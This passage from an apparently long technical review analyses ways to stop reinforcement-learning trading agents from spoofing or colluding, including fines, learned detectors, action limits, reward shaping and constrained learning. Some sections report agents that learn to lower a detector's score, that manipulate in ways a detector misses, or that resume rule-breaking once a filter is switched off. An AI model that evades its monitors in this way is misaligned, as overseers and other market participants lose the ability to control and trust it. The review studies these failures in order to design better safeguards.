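The researchers also tried making manipulation unreliable, so that a false order moved the blockage only 50 per cent or 10 per cent of the time. Manipulative actions remained among the best choices in both cases, and the researchers concluded that fines work better. Recalculating the values for the top left square gives more mixed results.

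| Chance that a false order works | Best manipulative plan | Honest route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.1 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 14.6 | 12.6 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 12.6 |

When false orders work 50 per cent of the time, manipulation survives because the trader can keep trying. Under the paper's rules, a false order aimed off the edge of the grid doesn't reduce the reward but can still move the blockage, so the best plan is to repeat these orders until one works and then trade honestly. At 10 per cent, this takes too long and the honest route is better. Manipulation then at best equals honest trading, and only in squares where the way is already clear and both kinds of order reduce the reward by the same amount. At that success rate, a tiny fine would have removed manipulation completely.

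The more serious limitation is that the model labels certain actions as manipulative and fines them every time, whereas no regulator has such labels. In the later market maker model, spoofing is a sequence of ordinary orders, so there is no single action to fine.

### Charging for time spent spoofing

*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) adds an expected fine to a more realistic trading problem. An investor has five minutes to sell 30 Intel shares. She can post sell orders at the best ask, sell immediately at the best bid, or add large false bids that make the order book buy-heavy. The false bids attract buyers and push the price up, but they may also execute and leave her with more shares to sell.

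The trader's objective is her revenue, less a penalty for holding shares and a charge for every second of spoofing. The charge represents the fine she expects from the authorities. The paper estimates the behaviour of the order book from Nasdaq data for October 2017, calculates the best strategy and averages the results over 10,000 simulations.

| Charge per second of spoofing | Shares sold by limit order | Shares sold by market order | False bids filled | Extra revenue, before the charge |
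|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $12.13 |
| 2.7 cents | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $7.07 |
| 4 cents | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $0 |

At 4 cents a second, spoofing for the full five minutes would cost $12, almost the whole gain. It would also mean holding the shares longer, which the objective penalises. The investor therefore gives up spoofing completely.

Forty cents a share is an implausibly large gain on a $100 stock with a one-cent spread. The gain is this large because the other traders in the model never stop treating the false bids as genuine, and by the end of the five minutes the price is about 52 cents higher than it would otherwise have been. How the strategy responds to the charge is more informative than the dollar amounts.

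At a much lower charge, 0.45 cents a second, the investor spoofs for most of the sale but stops when she has few shares left, because a higher price is then worth little to her. The gain from spoofing grows with the size of the position, so real fines have to grow with it too, since a fine set for a small trader would hardly affect a large one. If the investor sells 9,000 shares in lots of 300, the gain rises to $3,639 and the equivalent of the 4-cent charge is $12 a second.

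### Why rare detection defeats a large fine

The charge in this model is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it. To a trader who cares only about average profit, a charge of 4 cents a second is the same as a one-in-a-million chance each second of a $40,000 fine. Separating the two shows how large a fine a regulator would need, and how likely it would have to be.

Suppose spoofing gains G, the authorities detect it with probability *p*, and the fine is F. The average profit from spoofing is G − *p*F, so the fine deters only if

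$$pF > G, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad F > \frac{G}{p}$$

The table applies this to the sale of 9,000 shares, where G is $3,639.

| Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters | Average profit if the fine is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,639 | −$996,361 |
| 10% | $36,390 | −$96,361 |
| 1% | $363,900 | −$6,361 |
| 0.1% | $3,639,000 | $2,639 |
| 0.01% | $36,390,000 | $3,539 |

A $1 million fine is 275 times the gain from a spoofed sale, so spoofing remains profitable on average if the authorities catch fewer than one such sale in 275. Detection may well be that rare. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang write that spoofing is very difficult to detect among the vast number of order book updates. They also describe a version in which one trader posts the false orders while a partner sells, so neither account shows the whole pattern.

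Raising the fine to make up for rare detection causes trouble if the authorities sometimes punish honest traders. If an honest sale draws a fine with probability *f*, then trading honestly also has an expected cost, and the condition becomes

$$(p - f)\,F > G$$

With detection at 1 per cent and false accusations at 0.2 per cent, the fine has to exceed about $455,000 to deter spoofing. An honest trader would then expect to lose $910 on every sale, a quarter of what spoofing earns. False accusations are a realistic worry because traders routinely cancel honest orders.

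### What a learner makes of a rare fine

These calculations assume a trader who knows the odds of being fined. A program that learns by trial and error has only its own past outcomes to learn from, so a rare fine may deter it too little or too much.

If each spoofed sale has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being detected and the fine is $5 million, spoofing loses an average of $1,361 per sale. But a Q-learner that treats each sale as one decision has a 37 per cent chance of never being caught in 1,000 spoofed sales. If it isn't caught and its learning rate is 0.1, it will value spoofing at $3,639 per sale, the full gain before fines.

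If the fine is reduced to $1 million, spoofing becomes profitable on average. A single fine still lowers the learner's estimate from $3,639 to −$96,361, and it takes 32 unpunished attempts to bring the estimate back above zero. If the learner then tries spoofing only through random exploration, say once in 600 decisions, this will take about 19,000 decisions. The same bias made Dou and colleagues' speculators give up profitable orders after unlucky losses. Copies of the same program might therefore behave differently, with some spoofing when the fine makes it unprofitable on average and others avoiding it when it is profitable.

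Delay weakens the fine further. With a discount factor of 0.95 per one-second step, a fine of $1 million that is sure to be imposed counts as about $5,900 if it arrives 100 seconds later and $35 if it arrives after 200 seconds. Investigations take far longer, so a regulator's fine will hardly affect what such a program learns unless the firm builds an immediate penalty into the training reward.

The firm is better placed than the regulator to penalise prohibited trading. In its own simulator, it knows who placed every order and can penalise each offence as it happens. It still has to define which sequences of orders count as offences, perhaps with a learned detector.

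No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested uncertain fines. The nearest evidence comes from Tran and Yu, whose agents faced punishment from rivals. Language models facing a rival that copied their last price kept prices high only if they valued future profit. Models that cared only about the current period undercut the rival until prices reached the competitive level. In the trading version, agents trained by reinforcement learning likewise learned to avoid provoking a rival that punished them according to a fixed rule. So trained agents do respond to a penalty, at least when they value the future and the penalty is prompt and reliable, whereas a regulator's fine is usually slow and uncertain.

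Tsaknaki and colleagues' round-trip trader learned from its trading cash flow, and its reward included no fine. They link its behaviour to misspecified rewards and call for careful reward design. They do not train a second agent on a corrected reward, so it remains unknown how large a penalty would need to be, or how regularly it would need to be applied, to prevent the behaviour.

### Inventory aversion

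The penalty on inventory in the 2023 market maker model was there to control risk, but if it is large enough it also stops manipulation. Cartea and colleagues prove that an algorithm which finds the best strategy will not spoof in any state with non-zero inventory if its inventory aversion λ exceeds a certain threshold. In the notation used earlier, where *h* is half the spread and p<sup>b</sup> and p<sup>a</sup> are the chances that a buy order and a sell order fill, the condition is that, for each state ω of the book,

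$$\lambda > h\,\frac{2/m + p^b_\omega - p^a_\omega}{p^a_\omega + 3p^b_\omega} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda > h\,\frac{2/m + p^a_\omega - p^b_\omega}{3p^a_\omega + p^b_\omega}$$

Here *m* is the smallest probability of any transition between states of the book, including staying in the same state, when nobody posts a large order. The first inequality applies to a market maker holding one unit, and the second to one that is short one unit. Larger positions have lower thresholds, so they need no separate check. García Arenas keeps this result in the 2025 version of the theory.

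The reason is the risk that the false order will trade. A market maker that holds one unit and posts a large bid may end up with two, which raises its penalty from λ to 4λ. If λ is high enough, this risk outweighs any improvement in the chance of selling later. The penalty does not depend on whether other traders are misled. If the false bid could never trade, as in Wang and Wellman's 2017 simulation, the risk would disappear, and greater aversion to holding inventory might even encourage spoofing because it makes a quick sale more valuable.

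The threshold is also far too high to be practical. For Apple at one-second intervals, it is at least 17 half-spreads, based on the estimates quoted earlier. The market maker would pay at least 17 times what it earns from a filled limit order for each second it held one share.

The same holds for other stocks. With three states of the book, *m* cannot exceed 1/3, so the threshold is always above 1.5 half-spreads. But a market maker with no inventory stops quoting as soon as λ passes one half-spread. Any fill would then cost more in penalty than it earned, and later trades could not make up the difference because the market maker's prospects are best at zero inventory. The theorem therefore guarantees honesty only when λ is already high enough to stop a market maker with no inventory from quoting. Cartea and colleagues' own rule of thumb is that inventory aversion has to be several orders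 of magnitude smaller than the spread.

The threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing may disappear well below it. Still, moderate increases seem to achieve little. The 2023 paper gives results for two market makers trading alone, one with an aversion of about 1 per cent of the spread and the other with a tenth of that. Starting with no inventory and acting every half-second, the more averse one spoofed Amazon's book 27.0 times in 50 steps and the less averse one 32.4 times. For Cisco the counts were 37.3 and 40.3. When they started with four Cisco shares, the more averse market maker spoofed slightly more, 9.5 times against 7.7. (The printed table seems to have these columns out of order. This reading is the only one in which a lone market maker's count does not depend on the inventory of a rival it never meets.)

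These results come from strategies that were calculated exactly. The paper's Q-learning runs kept both levels of aversion fixed and added a second market maker, so they do not isolate the effect of raising aversion.

### Leaving outside holdings out of the reward

Benchmark manipulation allows a simpler remedy, which is to leave ψβ, the payout on the agent's outside holding, out of the reward. The manipulators that Shearer and Rauterberg trained gave up trading profit only because their reward included this payout. Without it, only the loss remains, and the agent has no reason to push the price. In the example of the trader who overpaid by $5 to gain $20 on a derivative, the reward for the same purchases falls from $15 to −$5. This follows from the reward formula and does not depend on detecting manipulation.

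The drawback for the firm is that the program can no longer manage the two positions together. Suppose a firm holds a derivative that gains $1,000 for every dollar the share price rises, and protects itself by selling 1,000 shares short. Gains on one side cancel losses on the other. If the program's reward covers only the shares, the short position counts as an unprotected bet. If that reward also penalizes inventory, the program will buy the shares back and expose the firm to the derivative's full risk.

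The firm can avoid this by having someone else decide how many shares to hold and rewarding the program only for reaching that number cheaply. The incentive to move the benchmark then passes to whoever sets the target. A manager who orders a large purchase in the last minutes of the day can use the program to mark the close, even though its reward doesn't depend on the closing price.

The outside holding can also influence which program a firm chooses. If the firm trains twenty versions on share profits alone but keeps the one under which the whole desk earned the most, it may select a version that happens to push the benchmark in the direction that benefits that holding.

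A similar problem arises when the reward values the program's own shares at the latest market price. If the trader in the same example held 1,000 shares instead of the derivative, the two-cent rise would add $20 to their paper value, and overpaying would still raise the reward. Counting profit only when the program sells, as Byrd did with the spoofing learner, removes this paper gain from the reward.

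But Byrd's learner still spoofed, because it profited from the trades themselves. So does a trader who uses round-trip manipulation, which ends with no holdings. Narrowing the reward cannot help in these cases, because the only thing left to remove is trading profit, which the firm wants the program to earn.

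## Learned detectors and restricted actions

Trading profit has to stay in the reward, so a firm that wants to prevent spoofing needs another way to tell it from legitimate trading. Byrd tried three interventions on the spoofing learner. The first removed the orders that spoofing requires. The second left every order available but used a trained detector to shrink the reward for suspicious trades. The third used the same detector to make suspicious actions less likely. All three brought the detector's score close to zero. However, the two learners guided by the detector still earned far more than an honest trader in the same market, and the order-book traders still lost heavily.

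### Training the detector

Byrd ran the hand-written spoofer and the background traders through many simulated days, recorded each trader's orders and cancellations, and cut the records into 2,611,707 sequences of twenty actions. He labelled the 84,666 sequences from the spoofer, about 3.2 per cent, as "spoofing". He held back a fifth of the data, roughly 522,000 sequences, for testing.

The records listed four facts about each action: whether it was an order or a cancellation, whether it was on the buy or sell side, its price relative to the best quote, and its quantity. Byrd tested which of these a neural network needed.

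| Information given to the network | False alarms | Spoofing sequences missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 0 | 15,537 |
| Price | 294,816 | 7,055 |
| Buy or sell | 3,411 | 18 |
| Order or cancellation | 556 | 18 |
| Order or cancellation, and buy or sell | 88 | 4 |

Adding price or quantity to the last combination did not help, so the final detector uses neither. A different type of network reduced the errors to 36 false alarms and one missed sequence.

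The detector therefore can't distinguish a bid for 2,500 shares from a bid for one, although size is much of what makes a false bid misleading. It could still recognise spoofing because every example came from the same program. Byrd varied the size and distance of that program's bids but not its basic routine, which had a different rhythm of orders and cancellations from other traders' activity. Byrd also shuffled the sequences before dividing them, so the training and test examples came from the same spoofer. The near-perfect accuracy is good evidence that the network can recognise more of that spoofer's trading, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise other ways of spoofing. The unguided learner's average score of 0.755 does suggest that the detector recognises at least one closely related strategy.

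False alarms would probably be more common in a market where honest traders constantly cancel orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for testing controls on trading programs. The paper's own learned detector flagged 15 per cent of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions.

*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student follow-up to Byrd's work, reports 99.9 per cent accuracy with a transformer, a newer kind of network. Warlick also notes that a firm may trade through several connections to the exchange. To find spoofing spread across them, a detector has to check combinations of connections, and there are more than a million combinations for twenty connections.

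### Removing the orders a spoofer needs

The restricted learner is the control that made $405 a day in Byrd's earlier comparison. It could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, so it could not create false demand. It lost money on 5 per cent of days, and the average loss on those days was $195.

Restricting the learner's actions is the most dependable of the three interventions against spoofing, because it works however good the detector is. The learner's near-zero detector score adds little to that argument, since the detector was trained on patterns of bids and cancellations and the learner's record contains no such patterns. Nandi and colleagues make a similar point about their own restrictions. Their simulator rejected any order that would trade against another order from the same account, so their alarm for self-trading could not go off, and they conclude that zero alerts do not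 establish compliance.

The cost is that many honest strategies also need waiting orders, and a market maker cannot work without them. Nandi and colleagues tested milder limits, which reject a limit order if

- it is more than twice the typical quantity at the best prices,
- it would put the account's orders at a third price on the same side of the book, or
- it would trade against the account's own orders.

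A stricter version also caps the total size of the account's waiting orders on each side. Without this cap, several permitted orders could together exceed the size limit for a single order.

Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then received ordinary trading tasks. As a market maker, Sonnet completed about 15 per cent less two-sided trading under the stricter version of the limits. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels and only 9 broke the cap. Neither model triggered a spoofing alert even without the limits, so these sessions measure how much the limits hinder honest trading, not how much spoofing they prevent. The cap reduced the profit available from moving prices with displayed orders, but the reduction was smaller when only orders near the best price affected the market.

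Restrictions also prevent only those strategies that need the orders they remove. Byrd's restricted learner could still buy and sell immediately, which is all that round-trip manipulation requires.

Disabling one tactic may leave the rest of a scheme intact. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), a learner repeatedly accumulated shares, bought and sold at the same time to create false activity (wash trading), and then sold its holdings. It earned an average of 36.7 per cent over 2,000 simulated days. When the researchers removed the effect of wash trading on prices, the cycles became less frequent but continued, and the average return was 39.7 per cent. The difference in returns is small compared with the variation between runs, but the scheme evidently did not depend on wash trades moving the price.

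### Discounting suspicious profits

For the second intervention, Byrd restored all six actions and changed the reward. Whenever the learner closed a position at a profit *r*, it received

$$r' = r\,(1 - \Theta)$$

where Θ is the detector activation for its last twenty actions. A profit of $1,000 counts in full if the activation is 0, as $245 if it is 0.755, and as nothing if it is 1.

The table shows the results of this reward shaping and of action reranking, the third intervention, alongside those of the earlier traders. Profits are daily averages in dollars. The unguided learner's profit is for bids of 2,500 shares, while its activation is the average over all the bid sizes Byrd tested.

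| Trader | Detector activation | Own profit | Each slower order-book trader | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, honest | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
| Fixed, spoofing | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Unguided learner | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |
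| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |

Reward shaping cut the average activation by about 90 per cent, but the learner did not fall back on trading like the restricted one. A proportional discount gives it little reason to. As an approximation, treat a whole day's profit as one reward and apply the same activation to all of it. Spoofing then ranks below the restricted learner's trading only if

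$$61{,}764\,(1 - \Theta) < 405, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Theta > 0.993$$

At the unguided learner's activation of 0.755, spoofing would still count as about $15,100 a day, 37 times as much as the restricted strategy.

This approximation probably overstates how certain the detector has to be, because Byrd discounted profits but not losses, and the unguided learner had rare, very large losses. Byrd does not report the split between gains and losses, but if the learner's $61,764 came from $100,000 of gains and $38,236 of losses, an activation above 0.61 would be enough to put the restricted strategy ahead.

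A fine can make spoofing worse than doing nothing, whereas this discount can at most cancel the profit. The learner's best strategy is the one with the most profit left after the discount. A strategy that makes $19,987 at an activation of 0.072 is credited with roughly $18,500, so it earns a much higher reward than one that makes $405 with a perfect score. The formula applies equally to honest profits and profits from manipulation that the detector misses.

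The learner also had incomplete information about what caused the discount. The seven true-or-false facts it received included whether it had unfilled orders but not its last twenty actions. The same sale in what looked like the same situation could therefore earn the full reward one time and almost nothing another, and Q-learning would average the two rewards.

### Making suspicious actions less likely

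Action reranking leaves the reward alone and applies the detector before each choice. The program adds each possible action to the learner's last nineteen, calculates the activation Θ<sub>a</sub> of the resulting sequence, and chooses with probability

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)(1-\Theta_a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,j)(1-\Theta_j)}}$$

Reranking is Boltzmann exploration with each estimated value multiplied by 1 − Θ. The learner does not have to infer from its rewards which histories are suspicious, which may explain why reranking produced a slightly lower activation than reward shaping.

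The formula has a flaw when values are negative. Multiplying a negative value by a number below 1 brings it closer to zero, which makes the action more attractive. The table compares an action that the detector flags at 0.9 with an alternative at 0.

| Value of flagged action | Value of alternative | Chance of flagged action before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 31% |
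| −2 | −1 | 27% | 69% |

In the second row, the flagged action was the less likely choice before reranking and is the more likely one after it. This could happen when the learner holds a losing position and expects to lose money whatever it does. Byrd does not report how often estimated values were negative. The low average activation suggests that the problem was uncommon in these runs, but it could be common in a market where honest trading is less profitable.

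Even an activation of 1 does not rule an action out, because its exponent becomes zero and e⁰ is 1. Multiplying the probability instead of the value would correct both faults:

$$P(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}\,(1-\Theta_a)$$

A flagged action would then always lose ground to an unflagged one, and an action with an activation of 1 would never occur.

Another weakness is that spoofing still earns its full reward whenever it happens, so the learned values may still favour it. If a firm switched the detector off after training, the program might go back to spoofing. Byrd did not test this, but Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, ran a similar test with a simpler rule. They trained a program to sell shares while a filter kept its sales below 10 per cent of each minute's trading volume. In one run they turned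 the filter off halfway through the day, and the program soon sold about 20 per cent of a minute's volume.

### Did the guided learners stop spoofing?

Byrd concludes that the guided learners made good profits without learning to spoof. This conclusion is only as reliable as the detector, because the paper explicitly equates spoofing with high detector activation.

The other traders' results give reason for doubt. The guided learners earned about 40 times as much as the fixed honest strategy, and each slower order-book trader lost about 50 times as much as it did against that strategy. The fastest order-book trader went from a profit to a loss. These results resemble those of the fixed spoofing strategy, at very roughly half the scale.

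Part of the explanation may be that the guided learners still spoofed occasionally in ways the detector recognised. If the learner with reward shaping spoofed a tenth as often as the unguided one, in line with its activation, its spoofing would account for about $72,000 of each slower order-book trader's loss but only about $5,900 of its own profit. For the reranked learner, the same estimate gives a loss of $43,000 and a profit of $3,500. Most of the guided learners' profit must have come from something else.

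It could have come from legitimate skill. Both guided learners could bid slightly below the market price and wait, which is often a cheaper way to buy than accepting the best offer. Neither the restricted learner nor the fixed honest strategy did this. Warlick found that a deep Q-network in the same simulator sometimes learned to spoof but often learned to profit without it, so there may well be profitable honest strategies that Byrd's fixed trader did not use. The order-book traders' losses do not rule out legitimate skill, because a genuine bid for 2,500 shares makes the book look just as buy-heavy as a false one, and traders who follow the book may overpay in response to either.

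Alternatively, the guided learners may have manipulated the market in ways the detector missed. The detector was trained on a single spoofer and had no information about price or size, and both interventions favoured profitable sequences that it scored low. Earlier research summarised in *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) found that a manipulator trained against a detector can learn to lower the score it receives.

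Nandi and colleagues offer a way to separate these explanations. They run the same strategy twice with identical random events, once in a market that responds to displayed orders and once in a market that does not, and compare the trader's final wealth:

$$D = V_{\text{responsive}} - V_{\text{unresponsive}}$$

To apply this to Byrd's learners, one would keep the trained strategy unchanged and replace the order-book traders with copies that ignore its waiting bids. The learner should keep most of its $20,000 if it profits from buying cheaply, but lose most of it if it profits from misleading the order-book traders.

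A large D alone would not establish spoofing, because a genuine bid can also move the price. Researchers would also need to check whether the bids traded or were cancelled. An honest buyer's bids should often trade, and the buyer should be content when they do, whereas a spoofer's bids should mostly be cancelled around the time of a sale. Byrd reports neither the comparison nor what happened to the bids.

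A second detector that uses order sizes would also help. *ReguSim* (2026) tests language models as monitors of trading records. In one example, a trader cancelled seven large orders within nine records, while its two completed orders were for only 49 and 52 shares. All four models tested on this case identified it as spoofing. In another example, two of the four flagged an innocent trader for wash trading because someone else's suspicious trades surrounded its own. These examples do not give error rates, but the models used information that Byrd's detector never received.

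### Shaping that cannot change the best strategy

Reward shaping began as a way to speed up learning, and its best-known theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can safely add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*. Here Φ, the potential, is any fixed number that the designer assigns to each state.

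The extra rewards offset each other over time. Suppose a designer tries to discourage false bids by assigning a potential of −100 to the state in which a false bid is waiting, and 0 to every other state. With γ = 0.9, posting the bid brings an extra reward of 0.9 × (−100) − 0 = −90. Cancelling it at the next step brings 0 − (−100) = +100, which is worth 90 when discounted back to the moment of posting and so offsets the whole penalty.

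The same cancellation happens along any sequence of states, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out. If *F*<sub>k</sub> is the extra reward at step *k*, the discounted total over T steps is

$$F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F_{T-1} = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded and trading continues indefinitely, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so every strategy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking does not change. If trading stops at a fixed time, the final potential must not depend on the learner's actions, so designers usually set it to zero.

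If spoofing is the most profitable strategy, it remains so under any potential-based shaping. Byrd's discount is not potential-based. It takes money from some strategies and never returns it, so it can change which strategy is most profitable. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A firm trying to prevent spoofing wants the optimal policy to change, but it may not get the change it wanted. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress towards a goal, learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

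Potential-based shaping can still affect what a program learns in limited time. According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, it has the same effect on the learner's updates as different starting Q-values. A learner with only ten days of training might therefore miss spoofing, or find it sooner.

*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) uses such shaping to train a market maker among traders who follow the balance of the order book. At each step, the change in the market value of the market maker's inventory is added to its reward. These changes cancel over the session, apart from the value of any inventory left at the end, but they give the market maker feedback long before it sells. The same feedback would also help it learn a manipulative strategy faster if that were the most profitable one available.

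### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps profit and misconduct separate. The designer defines a cost, such as the number of rule violations, and sets a limit *d* on its expected total. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{profit}}(\pi) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_{\text{cost}}(\pi) \le d$$

where each J is an expected total. A common method turns the constraint into an adjustable fine λ and trains on profit minus λ times the cost. If the cost is above the limit, the algorithm raises λ. If the cost is below the limit, it lowers λ, though never below zero. The designer chooses how much misconduct to tolerate, and training finds the necessary fine.

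Byrd's results give a sense of the size of that fine. If the cost is the average detector activation, λ has to exceed

$$\frac{61{,}764 - 405}{0.755} \approx 81{,}300$$

dollars a day per unit of activation before the restricted learner's trading beats unguided spoofing. A limit on the average also permits some spoofing. With *d* = 0.05, a program could trade like the unguided learner about 7 per cent of the time and still comply.

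Borjigin and He call their share-selling program a constrained learner, although they enforced the limits with fixed penalties and a filter rather than an adjustable penalty. The program had to sell 100,000 shares in a day without exceeding 10 per cent of trading volume in any minute or accepting prices too far below the market. The filter cut any oversized order to the permitted size. A version trained with the penalties but run without the filter broke the rules 1.7 times a day. With the filter there were no violations, and selling cost 2.15 hundredths of a per cent, compared with 2.05 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

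This works because a computer can check each order against a volume limit before sending it. Spoofing depends on how several orders relate to each other, so a filter against it would need a detector and would miss whatever the detector missed. The experiment also could not have revealed spoofing of the kind Byrd studied, because the program could only sell shares and had no way to post false bids.

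*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends constrained planning and independent monitoring for trading programs, partly to prevent inadvertent spoofing, but does not test either method. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a profit-seeking learner under such a constraint in a market where manipulation is profitable and checked whether the manipulation stopped.

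## Changing the learning rule or the market

A firm or an exchange can also keep the profit reward and change how the program learns or the market it learns in. Neither change requires anyone to recognise a false order or a collusive price, which is the difficult step in using fines and detectors. Researchers have mostly tried new learning rules to prevent high prices and new market rules to prevent spoofing.

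### Learning from prices the program did not charge

Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, let sellers update their estimates for other prices too. Two sellers with a cost of 2 per unit choose among 100 prices up to 10. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and a tie splits them equally. Full competition would bring the price down to 2.03 or 2.13, the first two steps above cost. The sellers have no memory and maximize only current profit, so the threat of later punishment cannot deter a price cut.

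Every estimate starts between 10 and 20, which is more than a seller can earn at any price, so the sellers try many prices before they settle. The table shows the final prices over 100 runs.

| What the seller updates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Every price, knowing demand and the rival's price | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Other prices, knowing only that a higher price never sells more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

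In one run with ordinary updating, the sellers settled at 8.89 and each earned about 3.4. Either could have earned 6.8 by charging 8.79. But a seller lowers its estimate of what 8.79 earns each time it charges that price and loses the customers to a cheaper rival. Once the estimate falls below 3.4, the seller has no reason to try 8.79 again. A seller that updates its estimates for every price works out in each period what 8.79 would have earned, so it undercuts its rival.

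The third rule needs much less information. A seller that sells nothing at 6 infers that it would have sold nothing at any higher price, and lowers its estimates for all those prices. The estimates for high prices therefore fall before the sellers can settle on one. The rule would have little effect on sellers who had already met at 8.89, because each could infer only that it would keep its half of the customers at 8.79, which would earn it slightly less than it already makes.

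These sellers could not punish each other, so the experiment shows that better updating removes high prices caused by a failure to learn, but not that it breaks up a cartel held together by punishment. Asker and colleagues report that the learning rule probably also matters for programs with memory and patience, but give no figures for them here.

### Market makers facing informed traders

Learning is harder for a market maker, because some of its customers know more than it does. In *Q-Learning and Algorithmic Market Making*, Guarino, Jehiel and Symons-Hicks (2025) had two Q-learners quote prices for an asset worth either 98 or 102, with equal probability. Three in ten traders know the true value, and the rest buy or sell at random. Competitive market makers would buy at 99.4 and sell at 100.6. After a million rounds, the Q-learners were buying at 98 and selling at 102, a spread more than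 three times as wide.

Guarino and colleagues then replaced one learner with a market maker that always offered to buy at 99 and sell at 101. The remaining learner could have sold to every buyer at 100.95, for an average profit of about 0.175 a round. Instead, it learned to quote prices at which it never traded.

The cause is bad luck combined with a high learning rate. A sale at 100.95 loses 1.05 if the asset is worth 102. With a learning rate of 0.1, two such losses in a row are enough to push an accurate estimate of 0.175 below zero:

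$$0.9 \times 0.175 - 0.105 = 0.0525 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 0.0525 - 0.105 = -0.058$$

Each round has a 32.5 per cent chance of a losing sale, so one soon occurs. A price that never trades then looks better, because its estimate is zero. The fixed rival could neither cooperate nor punish, so collusion cannot explain the result.

Slower learning helped only a little. A learning rate of 0.01 narrowed the spread between two learners from 4 to about 3.5, but a rate of 0.001 widened it again because the programs had not learned enough by the end. Prices converged to the competitive level, without any random exploration, when a market maker that sold at 100 could infer that it would also have sold at any lower price and had basic information about the other quotes. Guarino and colleagues also prove this result for learning rates that shrink gradually. They contrast this convergence with 2022 simulations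 by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, in which learning market makers also charged more than the competitive price, apparently because of limited learning capacity.

A single firm would gain from this change, since the improved learner undercut the fixed rival and took all the trading profit. If every firm adopts it, though, the profits from wide spreads disappear. Firms might not make the change unprompted, since Dou and colleagues' speculators tended to settle on high learning rates that kept their joint profits high.

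### More exploration

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that trade electricity using batteries and see only past prices and their own payoffs. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophistication, and that a regulator might correct it by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening while the programs learn.

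A Harvard thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, added a program designed to maximise everyone's welfare to Abada and Lambin's model and to a simpler one. This brought no worthwhile improvement, and neither did limits on battery and output capacity. A suitable tax or a scheme of rewards and punishments improved welfare in both models, but these interventions change the agents' reward.

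Exploration is also unlikely to prevent collusion that depends on punishment. Koulouris and Campajola's neural-network traders repeatedly came close to the competitive outcome during training but still moved away from it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let such agents learn from untried prices. In the closest test, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained their generators, which ended the punishment but did not systematically lower bids. An effective remedy may therefore have to address both causes of high prices.

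### Tick size and the spread

Even perfect learners stop undercutting at some point, because the exchange's tick sets the smallest possible price cut. Suppose two sellers charge *k* ticks above cost and share the customers. Each earns *k*/2 ticks per customer, and undercutting by one tick would earn *k* − 1, so undercutting pays only if

$$k - 1 > \frac{k}{2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k > 2$$

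Competition can therefore leave the price up to two ticks above cost, and halving the tick halves that margin. The margin explains very little of the high prices in Asker and colleagues' experiment, where two ticks equaled 0.2 and the median price was more than 6 above cost. A smaller tick also gives a program more prices to learn about, which may delay competition.

A narrower spread also reduces the incentive to spoof. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, spoofing stops being optimal as the spread goes to zero, because market orders then cost almost nothing and selling unwanted shares immediately is better than waiting for a false bid to attract buyers. The profit from buying at the bid and selling at the ask disappears too.

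Narrowing the spread is a weak remedy at realistic spreads. If the chances of a fill stay the same, only the ratio of the spread to inventory aversion matters, so cutting the spread to a tenth has the same effect as making the market maker ten times as averse to inventory. In the earlier comparison of lone market makers that started with no inventory, a tenfold difference in aversion changed how often they spoofed only modestly.

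The tick also limits how far the spread can fall. Cisco's spread averaged 1.005 ticks at five-second intervals, so it could hardly narrow further unless the exchange reduced the tick. A smaller tick would probably also change the queues and the chances of orders being filled, which the model holds fixed.

### More orders near the asset's value

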